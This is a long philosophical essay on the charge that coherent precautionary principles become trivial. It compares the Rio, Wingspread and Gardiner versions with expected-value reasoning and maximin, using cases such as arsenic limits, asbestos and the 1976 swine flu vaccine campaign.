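# The charge that coherent precautionary principles become trivial

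## The dilemma and the ideas behind it

A precautionary principle calls for action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. In the mid-1970s, West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and diplomats later wrote the idea into agreements on the North Sea, the climate and biological diversity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) wrote that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators disregarded as a danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

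Critics say that precautionary principles face a dilemma. If a version is strong enough to require a precaution, then, applied evenly, it also rules that precaution out. If defenders qualify it until it is consistent, it gives regulators no guidance beyond what an ordinary weighing of risks would give. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this "the dilemma objection" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, and remarks that most defenders have answered only the part about incoherence.

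### Two texts and their common structure

Two documents come up in nearly every discussion. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden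 of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The philosophers Per Sandin, in 1999, and Neil Manson, in 2002, analysed texts like these and found the same three components. The harm condition specifies what sort of damage triggers the principle, the knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence for that damage has to be, and the remedy is what people must then do. Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson could generate many versions by varying the three components. The table lists the components for the two texts above and for a harsher one, the final declaration of the 1994 Seas at Risk conference, as quoted by Clarke (2009) in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*.

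| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not yet established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent carries the burden of proof |
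| Seas at Risk | A worst case that is "serious enough" | A small amount of doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

A weak version only rules out lack of certainty as a reason to postpone precautions. The Rio text is the standard example. A strong version requires precaution whenever a serious harm is possible or plausible. Seas at Risk is clearly strong, but Wingspread is harder to place, for reasons explained below.

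### Probability, expected value and the worst case

The charge of triviality compares precautionary principles with a rival, expected-value reasoning. For each option, this method multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then selects the option with the highest sum. In Sunstein's example, the choice is between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is 0.01 × $1,980, or $19.80, so expected-value reasoning slightly favours it, but most people would gladly pay the $20.

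Expected-value reasoning leaves open how bad each outcome is, so their preference does not show that they reject it. In dollars, the large loss is 99 times the small one. For anyone who regards it as more than 100 times as bad, perhaps because it would mean missing the rent, the same calculation favors the sure loss of $20. Much everyday caution, including buying insurance, fits within expected-value reasoning in this way. Governments usually apply the method through cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts price outcomes by what people would pay to get or avoid them, weight the prices by probability, and rank policies by net benefit.

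Sunstein's example assumes that the chooser knows the odds. Decision theorists call this a situation of risk, a usage that goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Another instance is a $1 bet that pays $5 if a fair die lands on one chosen face, which anyone can work out loses money on average. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not support precise probabilities. Suppose the chooser can tell only that the chance of losing the $1,980 is between 0.5 and 2 per cent. The expected loss is then between $9.90 and $39.60, so it could be more or less than a sure $20.

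Some defenders would use cost-benefit analysis for decisions under risk and precaution for decisions under uncertainty. Clarke doubts that this division works, because pure cases of either kind are rare. Generals put rough odds on their strategies while admitting that war is full of surprises, and insurers price car policies although their tables leave out much about driving. The two approaches therefore compete over many of the same decisions.

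Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is why people looking for a rule for deep uncertainty keep coming back to it. In Sunstein's case it picks the sure loss of $20, and it would still do so if the chance of the large loss fell to one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while B yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects A, because 6 is better than 5. If the first scenario has a probability of 99 per cent, the expected value of A is 6.99 and that of B is 14.90, yet maximin still selects A, which looks absurd.

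### Strong versions and their own remedies

Sunstein charges that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". His charge differs from the simplest complaint, which is that such a principle costs too much because a society that pays to remove every improbable danger will ruin itself. He thinks this complaint misses that poverty also kills people, so a principle that demands precautions against every threat to health would demand precautions against that ruin too.

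For his argument, he defines the precautionary principle as requiring the government to regulate whenever a danger to people or the environment is possible, no matter how speculative the evidence or how expensive the rules. Merely claiming that a danger exists does not trigger this duty, but the threshold of scientific plausibility is minimal.

He illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from about five to 112 a year, at an annual cost of more than $200 million. On the highest estimate, keeping the old limit risks over a hundred deaths a year, so the strong version requires the tighter limit. But in 2001 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency described places in the West and Midwest, with natural arsenic at 700 parts per billion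 and more, where the cost of cleaning the water had forced suppliers to close, leaving their customers to dig wells and drink worse water. A tighter limit thus carries a plausible risk of poisoning people, so the strong version also forbids it. It forbids a compromise of, say, 20 parts per billion too, because that leaves some arsenic in the supply and may still push some suppliers out of business. The strong version therefore rules out every option, including keeping the old limit.

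The wells are what Sunstein calls a substitute risk, a new danger that regulation creates. He also counts the benefits that regulation withholds. Lengthy testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die for lack of good ones. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) again charges that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

Clarke argues that many officials and campaigners missed this plain contradiction because people apply a strong version of the principle to one proposed action at a time, without comparing alternatives. Someone who asks only whether the tap water is dangerous, for example, doesn't consider the wells. Sunstein puts more emphasis on psychology. People give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, and a vivid danger makes them overlook others.

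Defenders of the principle have accused Sunstein of choosing an easy target. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects in his 2011 book on risk and precaution that Sunstein lets any risk, however slight, trigger the principle, and that he assumes acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most published versions apply only to severe harm, and in many historical cases one danger was much greater than the other. These are fair points against the definition Sunstein chose, and the obvious repair they suggest is to reserve the principle for disasters.

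Manson's 2002 paper shows why that repair fails on its own. He considered a principle he called the "catastrophe principle". Its harm condition is a catastrophic effect and its knowledge condition is bare possibility, so people must adopt the precaution if an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. Clarke retells Manson's example, in which the American government considers the emission cuts of the Kyoto Protocol. Climate change could be catastrophic, so the principle demands the cuts. Yet deep cuts mean large changes in how Americans live, and those might set off a global depression, then chaos, then the replacement of American democracy by a dictatorship. Because this outcome is possible, however unlikely, the principle also forbids the cuts.

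The argument has the same structure as an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against losing everything in the afterlife. The objection is that there might instead be a god who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe for the sake of safety. If a disaster only has to be possible to count, every choice could lead to one.

The natural next step is to demand better evidence by setting a fixed threshold, called a *de minimis* condition, that a threat must cross before the principle applies. This presumably rules out Manson's dictatorship. But Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own side effects cross the same threshold, as contaminated wells might. The remaining charge is narrower than Sunstein's. With a demanding threshold, the principle will give usable advice about many remedies,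 and it contradicts itself only where a remedy's dangers also satisfy its harm and knowledge conditions. Unfortunately, those are often the decisions people are arguing about.

### Context and duty

In 2006, Sandin offered another response to the dilemma. He argued that an action is precautionary only with respect to a particular danger, which depends on the context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection. Overuse of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, but that danger is not at issue in the operating theatre, so the principle does not recommend both using and avoiding the drug.

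Steel finds no justification for deciding in a context that leaves out plausible and serious harm. Anyone setting policy on antibiotics before surgery should think about resistance. Sandin's reply even helps the critics, since Sunstein's diagnosis was that the principle seems to work only as long as people focus on one threat. Steel also considers a more charitable reading of Sandin, on which the problem comes from framing. A rule may favour antibiotics for a particular patient but oppose them as a general practice, and any decision rule can give different answers under different framings. The critics' charge, however, concerns a single framing. Even if the question is only about general practice, a strong version of the principle still recommends both for and against antibiotics.

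Other defenders appealed to ethics. Most moral philosophers hold that negative duties, or duties not to harm, weigh more than positive duties to do good, so causing a child to drown is worse than failing to rescue one. In 2006, John Weckert and Jim Moor proposed using this distinction to break the tie. They argued that if a new technology may harm people and a ban would only withhold a benefit, the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to do good, and the technology should be banned.

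According to Steel, this gets a regulator's position backwards. A government whose regulation injures people has breached a negative duty, whereas protecting the public from somebody else's chemicals is a positive duty. Ranking negative duties above positive ones would therefore tend to count against precaution.

Clarke adds that the ranking often can't settle a case because the same kind of duty falls on both sides. Weckert and Moor also recognise intermediate duties, duties to prevent harm that one's own past conduct may cause. In the Kyoto case, the American government has such a duty on each side, because Americans helped to cause the warming and their government helped to create the social conditions in which hardship could turn into unrest. Negative duties also don't always take priority. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb, and the only way to stop him is to knock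 him out with a rock, it seems right to throw the rock. Somebody therefore has to judge how much each duty weighs in the case at hand, and the decision then rests on that judgement rather than on the principle.

### Weak versions and the ordinary weighing of risks

A weak version avoids these problems because it doesn't require any particular action. Sunstein doesn't object to such versions, but he writes that they "state a truism", since people buckle their seat belts and buy smoke detectors without waiting for proof that an accident will happen. He does think the truism is useful for answering people who want certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure that the problem was real, and companies facing regulation like to encourage that attitude.

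Expected-value reasoning already rules out ignoring a possible loss because it is unproven. In the example with the $20, a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980 counts for $19.80, and ignoring it makes the arithmetical mistake of treating 0.01 as zero. Clarke therefore reads the Rio text as an instruction to do cost-benefit analysis properly. On his reading, analysts must also count dangers that science has not established with full certainty, but need change nothing else. He thinks that looking for the best weak version of the principle therefore amounts to looking for the best form of cost-benefit analysis.

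The words "cost-effective" in the Rio text support the same point, and Turner and Hartzell call them a fudge. They also note that the text requires so little that a company can take no precautions at all and still conform to it perfectly, provided that it never cites scientific uncertainty as its excuse.

Official practice gives the critics some support. In 2000, the European Commission explained how it would use the principle, asking for measures proportional to the chosen level of protection and for an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein approves of nearly all of it, but he objects to one sentence, which gives the protection of health precedence over economic considerations. Taken literally, that sentence goes beyond weighing costs and benefits, and he argues that it would justify an enormous expense for a very slight gain in health.

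The Wingspread Statement can fall on either side of the dilemma, Clarke observes, depending on what the proponent of an activity has to prove. If the proponent need only show that the likely benefits exceed the likely costs, the statement is a weak version that cost-benefit analysis can implement. It becomes a strong version if the proponent must show that there is no risk of serious harm at all, and the problems illustrated by the wells and the dictatorship then arise again.

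Turner and Hartzell tried to make the Wingspread principle precise by rewriting it. The principle does not specify who should take precautionary measures, so they assigned the duty to whoever does or contributes to the activity, and then had to ask whether a shopper who buys genetically modified food contributes. The principle protects both health and the environment, but these aims can conflict, as when a crop that feeds hungry people damages an ecosystem. A low threshold for what counts as a threat makes the principle apply to every risky activity, while a high one excludes cases where the science is unsettled, which are the cases it was meant for. One can almost always imagine a further safety measure, so they added that the measures should be the most cost-effective ones. Identifying those requires the cost-benefit analysis that the principle was supposed to replace. The less evidence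 is needed to trigger the principle, the less anyone will know about which remedy works.

They conclude that each gain in precision makes the principle less plausible, and that its plausibility probably comes from its vagueness. They acknowledge that this is a suspicion, and it rests on one text and a few amendments. Philosophers have since produced far more exact formulations. One of them, Martin Peterson, has also tried to prove that precautionary principles conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Steel has built a version around the requirement that a precaution pass its own test.

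### Three questions for every version

The dilemma is a claim about all precautionary principles, so a single counterexample would refute it. Whether a given version is a counterexample depends on the answers to three questions.

To be consistent, a precautionary principle must never both require and forbid the same option, or forbid every option, within one framing of one decision. Sunstein's strong version fails this test in the arsenic case, while the Rio Declaration's wording passes easily.

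A precautionary principle gives a distinct verdict when it recommends something that expected-value reasoning would not recommend on the same evidence and values. For a fair comparison, both methods must start from the same view of how bad each outcome is, because someone who can change those values freely can make expected-value reasoning agree with almost any cautious choice, as with the $20 and the missed rent.

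Those verdicts may not be determinate, meaning that they may not single out one option. A version of the principle might rule out the worst gamble, for reasons that expected-value reasoning does not recognise, but give a regulator no help in choosing among the six remaining policies. Expected-value reasoning can also be indeterminate. If the chance of loss were known only to lie between 0.5 and 2 per cent, it would not settle the choice between the gamble and the sure $20. A precautionary principle that did settle it would provide guidance that expected-value reasoning does not.

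## The weak version: uncertainty is no reason for delay

Critics call the Rio clause empty for two reasons. Sunstein thinks that people already follow weak versions, which is partly a claim about how officials behave, so historical evidence can test it. Clarke argues that anyone who weighs risks properly obeys the clause automatically, which is a point about logic that historical evidence can't settle.

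### A rule about rules

Steel reads the clause as a restriction on how agencies make decisions. Under his Meta-Precautionary Principle, they should avoid decision rules that are "susceptible to paralysis by scientific uncertainty". The principle is "meta" because it is a rule about rules. It rules out some methods of choosing whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, but it doesn't determine which limit to choose.

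One such method is to refuse to act until someone proves causation. This leaves a dangerous product on sale while the science is unsettled, however bad the possible harm. Steel also objects to relying exclusively on cost-benefit analysis, because he takes it to justify a precaution only if someone can show that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, which requires numerical probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore reads his principle as advice against cost-benefit analysis when those probabilities are unavailable.

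The arsenic case shows how much this excludes. The tighter limit would have cost roughly $200 million a year. On the lowest estimate it would have saved five lives a year, at $40 million each, and on the highest estimate each life saved would have cost $1.8 million. Suppose the agency will spend up to $6 million to save a life. The limit is then worth its cost if it saves at least 34 people a year. An agency that demands proof of a net benefit can't adopt the limit, since the true number might be five, and it will keep the old one until somebody narrows the range. Steel's principle forbids treating a failure to prove net benefit as a decision in favour of the status quo, a habit that often accompanies cost-benefit analysis. But an agency can still use cost-benefit analysis under the principle if it settles on a best estimate of, say, 50 lives and acts on it.

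Toxicologists already have a way around the problem. To set an acceptable dose for humans, they take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. They don't first have to establish how much more sensitive people are than rats. The factor substitutes for that knowledge until someone obtains it, so regulators can enforce a limit in the meantime.

### Late warnings and false alarms

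The history of asbestos suggests that officials don't always follow the clause. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* covers the British part of that history in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of studies of hazards on which governments acted too late. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with diseased lungs who said that the other ten or so people in his workroom had all died. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

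In 1911, experiments on rats gave further reason to suspect that asbestos was harmful. The Factory Department still concluded in 1912, and again in 1917, that it did not have enough evidence to justify further action. Insurers in the United States and Canada needed less evidence, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In a study published in 1930, British officials finally examined 363 workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more in the job.

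Waiting for proof was a particularly bad policy here because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time people fell ill, factories had usually become cleaner, so anyone could say that present conditions were safe, and nobody could refute this for another few decades. An agency that insisted on proof of harm from current exposure could have kept permitting asbestos indefinitely.

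However, much of the delay had other causes. Britain's 1931 dust regulations had led to only two prosecutions by 1968. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that normally kills within a year, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The chapter cites a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. By 1965 the causal link was no longer in serious doubt, and the obstacles that Gee and Greenberg describe in that period are largely profits, jobs and industry cartels. An official who put off a ban for those reasons was not breaking the Rio clause. The clear breaches are the inquiries of 1912 and 1917.

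A rule about procedure did eventually make a difference, when Canada challenged the French ban on asbestos at the World Trade Organization. The Appellate Body held in 2001 that a country can defend a health measure with qualitative evidence and need not produce a quantitative risk assessment. France might have lost if the judges had required one. They also held that a government may rely on respected scientists who are in the minority.

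*Late Lessons* collects cases in which the warnings proved right, so it can't show how often early action is a mistake. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for the mistakes. They defined a regulatory false positive as a case in which authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. High confidence starts at 67 per cent on a scale taken from climate science. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews with experts, then checked each one against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where no such review existed, they turned to national agencies and then to journals.

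Only four of the 88 met the definition. About a third concerned real risks, and the evidence on about another third was still unsettled. The table lists the categories, with examples from a later account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

| Category | Why a case belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
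| Jury still out | No high confidence that the activity is harmless | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised a concern but no authority restricted anything | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
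| False positive | The authorities acted and the risk was not there | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American farm policy after an outbreak of corn blight, and reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and colleagues conclude that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

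That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or an ambiguous statistical association as a cause. The large "jury still out" category is also a problem, because harmlessness is very hard to establish. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A regulation against an imaginary danger could therefore stay in the "jury still out" category for decades. The 88 cases are also complaints about regulation rather than a random sample of regulatory decisions, so four in 88 is not an error rate.

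Steel's own review of alleged overreactions gives the defenders better support because it examines the consequences of the mistakes. He found that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that the measures they did impose were mostly limited and easy to reverse, like the saccharin label. He thinks delay is the more common error because the people who benefit from an activity tend to be influential and to benefit soon, while the harm is uncertain or far away.

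The swine flu case, however, exposes a difficulty in the clause itself. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, with a strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines for the whole American population. Some 40 million people had received one before it became clear that there would be no epidemic, and the programme itself caused some deaths. One government adviser had suggested producing the vaccine but stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Taken literally, the Rio clause counts against the adviser, who wanted to postpone a precaution for lack of certainty. Expected-value reasoning can favour such a wait, if useful information is likely to arrive soon and the delay costs little. (Other officials feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long once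 people were falling ill, which is a point about the cost of delay.)

A literal reading therefore does sometimes disagree with expected-value reasoning, but in cases like this it does so for a bad reason. Steel's reading avoids this problem and also removes the disagreement, because he objects to paralysis and continual delay, and a stockpile with a clear trigger for its use involves neither.

### Framing, burden of proof and belief

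Other defenders apply the principle to how a decision problem is set up. The philosopher Katie Steele (2006), in *The precautionary principle*, argues that it offers guidelines for this step and does not challenge the standard rules for solving the problem. In her view, decision-makers should compare each act with its feasible alternatives and include all potential outcomes, even those with uncertain probabilities. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* takes a similar position. It denies that the principle is "a prescribed formula" and recommends it as a way for decision-makers to make sure they are not ignoring uncertainty.

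Better framing can change what people choose. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances, because the material was often irreplaceable and could save more lives than it endangered. But many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s. Once mineral wool is included among the options, asbestos can come out worse on a simple count of lives saved and lost. Expected-value reasoning gives the same answer when it starts from the same options, and Steele doesn't suggest otherwise.

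Reversing the burden of proof has a larger effect. Normally the opponents of a product must show, to some standard, that it is harmful before a regulator will restrict it. Under a reversed burden, its makers must show, to some standard, that it is safe before they may sell it. The two rules give opposite answers whenever neither side can meet its standard, as in many cases where the evidence is unsettled. A regulator using expected-value reasoning would decide each of these cases by the stakes and the best available guess, and would probably allow some products that a reversed burden keeps off the market. A reversed burden therefore gives distinct verdicts, but it is much stronger than the Rio clause, and it may bring back the old contradiction. Food irradiation can destroy germs that make people ill, so a regulator who holds it back until someone has proved it safe exposes the public to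 another danger.

Defenders reply that they want proof to a reasonable threshold, not certainty. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would have the two sides share the burden of proof, with opponents of an activity supplying some evidence of serious harm and proponents supplying information about the activity. She also points out that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate it, while a company whose product everyone presumes safe may prefer not to know. This is a good argument for shifting the burden, as some proposals for regulating AI would do. People who reason by expected value can accept it too, since better information has value.

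Martin Peterson, who thinks he has proved that no precautionary principle works as a rule for choosing actions, proposes to keep it as a rule about belief. In his view, officials should try to hold beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his account includes a preference for false positives over false negatives and a requirement to consider all expert views. Stephen John defends a similar preference by distinguishing research science from regulatory science. Researchers guard against false positives because a false claim will mislead later work, but regulators want to avoid harm and should worry more about missing a real danger. In *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, Juzaszek (2025) argues that high stakes can change how much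 evidence a lawmaker needs before believing that something is dangerous, even though the stakes are not themselves evidence of danger.

Expected-value reasoning already works this way. A $20 precaution against losing $1,980 is worth buying once the chance of the loss exceeds 20/1,980, or about 1 per cent. If the possible loss is $198,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. An agency that acts only on statistically significant results would make better decisions if it followed John's advice, but someone who already calculates expected values would make the same decisions as before.

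Officials could get a different answer by inflating the probability. If they treat a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $1,980 as though it were 2 per cent, they will pay $20 to avoid an expected loss of $9.90. John Harris and Søren Holm object that discounting evidence in one direction distorts people's picture of the world and may eventually do more harm than good. In his review of Steel's book, Manson similarly complains that if scientists lean towards caution when they assess a hazard, and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to the assessment, they count the same possible harm two or three times.

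### Content without a choice

The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon interprets the weak version as permitting precautions, and calls it hollow because anyone can comply with it without ever taking one. Peterson goes further and argues that the weak version has no normative content. He holds that a principle has such content only if it gives a precise instruction for every input of information, and the weak version gives none.

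Peterson's standard is too demanding. A rule against hearsay doesn't settle whether a jury should convict, but it has content, since some defendants go free because of it. In *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, Ahteensuu (2007) makes the point using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of legal principles, in which a principle gives a reason for a decision without requiring it. Anyone who rejects the precautionary principle for leaving room for judgement would have to reject most other legal principles.

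McKinnon's objection is harder to answer. Steel can reply that his principle forbids something agencies really do, as the Factory Department did in 1912. But an agency that cares only about economic growth might approve every product, whatever the evidence. Scientific uncertainty would never paralyse this agency, so it seems to satisfy the meta-principle, even though its decision rule is terrible and it never takes a precaution. To condemn it, Steel needs a further principle about which harms to protect against and how much.

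The clause demands so little that even supporters of the supposedly opposite principle can accept it. In debates over AI regulation, campaigners for precaution often face campaigners for an "innovation principle", who warn against blocking useful technology. Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the losses from wrongly stopping an innovation as well as those from wrongly allowing it. Expected-value reasoning also requires regulators to consider both.

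Sunstein is therefore wrong if he means that everybody already obeys the clause. An agency that used to wait for proof would make different decisions after adopting it. But Clarke is still right that, on any sensible reading, the clause never rejects an option that expected-value reasoning recommends on the same evidence and values.

The weak version could still be useful under deep uncertainty, where expected-value reasoning may give no answer. If the odds of losing the $1,980 are too vague to settle whether to pay the $20, the weak version rules out keeping the $20 merely because the odds are vague. But someone may keep it for another reason, such as needing it for food, and the weak version doesn't help decide whether that reason is good enough.

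## Gardiner's version: avoid the worst case under strict conditions

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it works without probabilities. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based precaution on maximin, but only for circumstances in which he thought following it was sound. The table shows why maximin needs restricting, since it selects the cautious option in all three rows.

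| Choice | Cautious option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's jobs | A dull, badly paid job in New York | An interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, or death in a plane crash on the way |
| Gardiner's gamble | $50 or a slap on the wrist | $100 or being shot |
| Sunstein's numbers | 10 or −5 | 15 or −6 |

As Clarke recounts, the economist John Harsanyi devised the jobs example in 1975. Almost anyone would take the flight, since crashes are rare and the Chicago job is much better, but maximin takes neither fact into account.

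In Gardiner's gamble the same advice seems sensible, at least for someone with no idea of the odds, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown risk of being shot. But as Sunstein notes in *We simply do not know* (2024), the risky option may be better if we know that it will almost certainly pay the $100 and that the cautious one will almost certainly bring the slap. He uses his own numbers to show that the size of the differences matters too. Caution is attractive if −6 means death and −5 doesn't, but not if both are minor setbacks and 15 is much better than 10.

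### The four conditions

Gardiner borrowed most of his restrictions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they should use maximin, because the worst position in some societies would be intolerable and they could not go back on their choice. He regarded the rule as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which he described. Gardiner added a requirement of realism. His "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" tells decision-makers to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when all of these conditions hold:

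1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or have reason to discount sharply the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a lot about the better job, so the principle doesn't apply to the flight, and the case is not a counterexample. Gardiner's gamble meets all the conditions if the odds are unknown and the shooting is a credible threat.

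The demand for realism is meant to exclude fantasies such as Manson's American dictatorship. According to Clarke, Gardiner admits that he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. David Resnik, who defends a related principle, would look for scientific arguments, for example that a hypothesis coheres with other knowledge, explains the evidence or has a precedent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Resnik's account, a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible.

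Gardiner's principle is consistent because maximin ranks options against each other, so it cannot forbid them all. If emission cuts really could lead to a dictatorship as bad as any climate disaster, they would not guarantee an acceptable minimum, and the principle would not apply.

### Why almost every rule agrees

Sunstein complains that the conditions make the principle trivial. If people can remove an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe for $1, he says, they obviously should. Steel agrees that the conditions make the decision easy, and adds that many rules that usually conflict with maximin lead to the same choice here.

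The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the safe option yields 0, while the risky one either gains 1 or loses 1,000. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the expected value of the risky option is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000, or 1 − 1,001*p*. This is above zero only if *p* is below 1 in 1,001. At any higher chance of loss, expected-value reasoning already favors the safe option, even if nobody knows the exact odds.

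Other methods also favor playing safe. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best result the chooser could have had. The maximum regret is 1 for playing safe, which is the missed gain, and 1,000 for gambling. If both outcomes are treated as equally likely for lack of better information, the gamble has an expected value of −499.5. In 2011 the philosopher Greg Bognar combined equal probabilities with expected-value reasoning, found that the result matched Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applied, and concluded that the principle was redundant.

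Defenders answer that Bognar commits what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, in which people who don't know the odds calculate as though they did. That is a fair criticism of his method, but the verdict hardly depends on the method. Equal weights would favour the gamble only if someone divided the good outcome into more than 1,000 scenarios and gave each the same weight as the disaster.

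More generally, if the risky option can gain *G* or lose *L*, it has the higher expected value only when the chance of loss is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). Gardiner's conditions make *G* small and *L* large, which pushes this threshold towards zero. If his demand for realism also excludes the most improbable disasters, very few cases remain in which maximin and expected-value reasoning could lead to different choices.

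The principle can still settle some cases that expected-value reasoning leaves open. If experts can say only that the chance of losing 1,000 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected value of the gamble is between 0.90 and −9.01. Gardiner's principle favors the safe option. Following it gives up an expected gain of at most 0.90, so few people would object, but for the same reason it will seldom resolve a controversy.

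### Working outwards from the core

Gardiner presents these cases as a core from which people can develop a fuller account of precaution. Steel doubts that they can, because the core cases don't show which rule to follow once the conditions are relaxed. Hansson's example of a dying lake illustrates the difficulty. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save the lake, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the harm to the animals has a value of −5.

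| Option | If iron saves the lake | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Minimax regret selects the iron. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives weight to lost benefits. Both rules select the safe option when the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 1,000, so we can't use that case to decide which rule to trust at the lake.

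Some people doubt that Gardiner has found the right core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices used in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does.

McKinnon gives a moral reason to keep using maximin when precaution is expensive. She compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for climate measures that turn out not to be needed, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no measures and the Earth becomes barely habitable. In her view, justice puts the worst-off people, including those in later generations, before the total benefit. She therefore favors precaution even though nobody knows how probable the nightmare is. This extends the core principle to cases where precaution is expensive, but only for people who already accept her account of justice.

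### Arguments about whether the conditions hold

In *Ethics and climate change* (2010), Gardiner answers the charge of triviality by arguing that many disputes about precaution are really about whether his conditions hold. Sunstein had argued that the costs of cutting emissions are too large for anyone to consider them unimportant. Gardiner looks at what people would actually lose. If they could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for the same luxury goods, many would consider the loss unimportant, even if the cost in dollars were enormous.

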